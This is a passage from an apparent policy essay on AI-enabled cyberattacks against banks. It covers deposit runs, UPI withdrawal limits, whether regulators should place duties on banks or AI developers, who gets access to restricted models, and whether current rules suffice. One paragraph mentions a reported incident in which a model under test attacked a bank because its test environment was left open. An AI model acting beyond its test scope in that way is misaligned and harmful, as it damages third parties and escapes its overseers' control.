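Something like this happened in November 2023, when ransomware hit the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage could not settle its trades in US government bonds normally and for a time owed another bank, BNY Mellon, about $9 billion. Its parent supplied the money and the market kept functioning, but a longer failure at a bigger firm remains hypothetical.

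The third route is a loss of confidence. Payment Expert (2026) reported that the IMF warned in May that AI cyberattacks could cause funding strains and doubts about solvency. Customers who can't see their balance, or who hear that hackers have changed it, may move their money elsewhere. Deposits can leave fast. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, though no cyberattack was involved. None of the bank attacks of autumn 2026 seems to have caused a run.

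Ordinary UPI users can generally send only 100,000 rupees a day, which limits how quickly they could drain a bank through India's instant payment system. If a bank had deposits of 10 trillion rupees and 50 million UPI customers, and a tenth of those customers each moved the maximum, they would withdraw 500 billion rupees in a day, or 5% of deposits. Indian banks must keep roughly 18% of their deposits in government bonds and similar assets, so this bank could probably meet withdrawals on that scale for several days. But companies could move far larger sums through other systems, and they would probably be the first to leave.

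A run after a cyberattack would also be harder to stop. If a healthy bank runs short of cash, the central bank can lend it more the same evening. But if hackers have scrambled the records of who owns what, an RBI loan can't fix the problem, because the bank may have enough money and still not know whom to pay.

### Should the duties fall on banks or AI developers?

Bailey told banks to prepare and called on governments to support the safe release of AI models "as a priority". He wrote that many countries have no system for managing this. The ESRB likewise addressed its warning to AI providers, software makers and the maintainers of open-source code as well as to banks. In June Lagarde went further and called for global rules modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, as Stan (2026) reported in *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises*. The RBI and the American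 bank regulators have mostly directed their demands at banks, but banks are the firms they have legal power over, so this doesn't necessarily reflect a different view of who should act.

The case for putting duties on developers is that one model release can change the danger for thousands of banks at once, and a co-operative bank in Kerala can do nothing about it. If the developer gives software makers access three months before the release, the software makers can fix many flaws before criminals can use the model to find them. Bailey also warned that these risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*), so no bank supervisor can deal with them alone.

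The attackers in South Korea and Latin America didn't need a restricted model, and a rule in California can't stop a criminal from using a Chinese model already on their hard disk. The nuclear comparison is also weak, because enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can find, while copying a model takes a few hours and leaves no trace.

Duties on developers can probably give banks some months with each new generation of models, but not permanent safety. That time helps only if banks use it to patch. These duties make the most sense for the kind of incident Malhotra described, in which a model under test attacks a bank. The developer could have prevented it by closing off the test environment, and the bank had no way of knowing about the test.

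### Who should get the strongest models?

Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos left some banks with better defensive tools than others. Euro area banks were among those without access, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). The ESRB warned that relying on AI companies outside the EU creates strategic and geopolitical risks. India was in a similar position in the spring, when NPCI and a few banks sought early access.

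A bank with early access to the best AI model can search its own code for flaws while criminals are still using weaker tools. Banks without access have to wait, and an intruder may find their flaws first. If only American banks get the best model, attackers will probably spend more of their time on banks in other countries.

On the other hand, every additional organization with access to the model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. Many of the worst flaws are in software that thousands of banks share, and its maker can fix them once for everyone. It therefore seems unwise to give 500 banks a dangerous model so that each can find the same flaw.

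But the maker of a database can't see how a bank has connected it to 30 other programs, and mistakes in those connections often let intruders in. The best compromise is probably to give access to the model first to the makers of widely used software and to shared payment systems, and then to banks that can act on the results. NPCI would be a strong candidate in India, because a flaw in UPI affects nearly everyone. A small lender couldn't fix most of the flaws the model found, and attackers would have reason to steal the list.

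This argument may matter less in a year or two. Cheaper models keep catching up, so both banks and criminals will by then be able to buy models as good as today's restricted ones.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Several authorities think existing rules are largely sufficient. The British authorities said their May statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Buch told banks that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT security in finance, remains "highly relevant and valid". FSI Paper 28 also concludes that AI doesn't fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience but means banks must carry out established practices faster and more intensively. A new rulebook would also take years to write, and implementing it would occupy the people who should be installing patches.

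The same authorities' actions suggest that they aren't entirely satisfied. The Bank of England plans to consult on how banks manage cyber and IT risk, according to UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade body. New Zealand will introduce an Operational Resilience Standard in 2028 that requires deposit takers to identify their critical operations and limit how much disruption they will tolerate. The rule is sensible, but 2028 is a long way off when AI models improve every few months.

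American regulators have left a different gap, which concerns the AI that banks use themselves. In April the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC revised their guidance on how banks should manage models, for the first time in 15 years. They left out generative AI and AI agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving" (American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*). Banks are deploying agents now, and the omission leaves each of them to set its own standard, though it is understandable because detailed guidance might quickly go out of date. The RBI was bolder. In its April advisory it told banks to treat an agent with access to their systems like a senior administrator, and that advice will remain sound whichever model the agent runs on.

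Existing rules are weakest on failures that affect many firms at once. A supervisor can check that each of 50 banks has a recovery plan and never notice that all 50 plans depend on the same cloud company. The EU has gone furthest to address this. In November 2025 it named 19 critical technology suppliers under DORA, including the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, and put them under direct European oversight. Most countries still oversee such companies mainly through the banks that hire them, and a small bank is unlikely to get Amazon to change its contract.
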